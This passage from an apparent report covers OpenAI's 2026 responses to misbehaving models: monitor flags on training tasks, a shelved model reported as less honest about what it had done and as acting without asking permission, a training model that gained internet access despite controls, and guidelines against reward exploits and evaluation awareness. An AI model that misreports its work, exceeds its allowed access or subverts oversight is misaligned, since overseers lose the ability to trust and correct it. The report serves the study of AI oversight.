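The last row needs some caution because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the chain of thought, which has become less informative. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If it detected Astra's misbehaviour a little less than half as reliably as Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. The other three rows are based on what the models did, so they are stronger evidence that Astra is better behaved, at least in those situations.

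Penalties for cheating can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also changed the base-training data and taught the model its behavioural guidelines through many worked cases. The improvement also didn't last into the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved after internal tests. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than the earlier Astra about what it had done and would go ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which suggests that it thinks it can correct these faults after base training.

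### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face incident by slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In the meantime, it tightened isolation and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at Sol's level or above. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task.

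On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was separate and concerned a different model.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in these industries.

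Several of the guidelines concern the reward itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists them:

- Developers should review training tasks, both by hand and with agents, so that they don't reward exploits.
- Graders should penalize attempts to exploit the training environment.
- Developers should track evaluation awareness and set thresholds beyond which a run can't proceed.
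- Automated graders should not see the chain of thought.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They would keep training on outcomes but add much more human work around it, which conflicts with the idea of a loop that needs people less and less.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now trained its frontier models without live internet access. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. This is the closest anyone outside the company has come to testing directly whether training has this effect,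 because Apollo will have access to training data and to versions of the models saved during training. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi objects that the assessors will get less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and that monitorability would be the main criterion for the first. OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.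 R1-Zero's kind of training produces those improvements, so if a limit relied on perplexity alone, a model could gain a great deal of ability through reinforcement learning without reaching the threshold.
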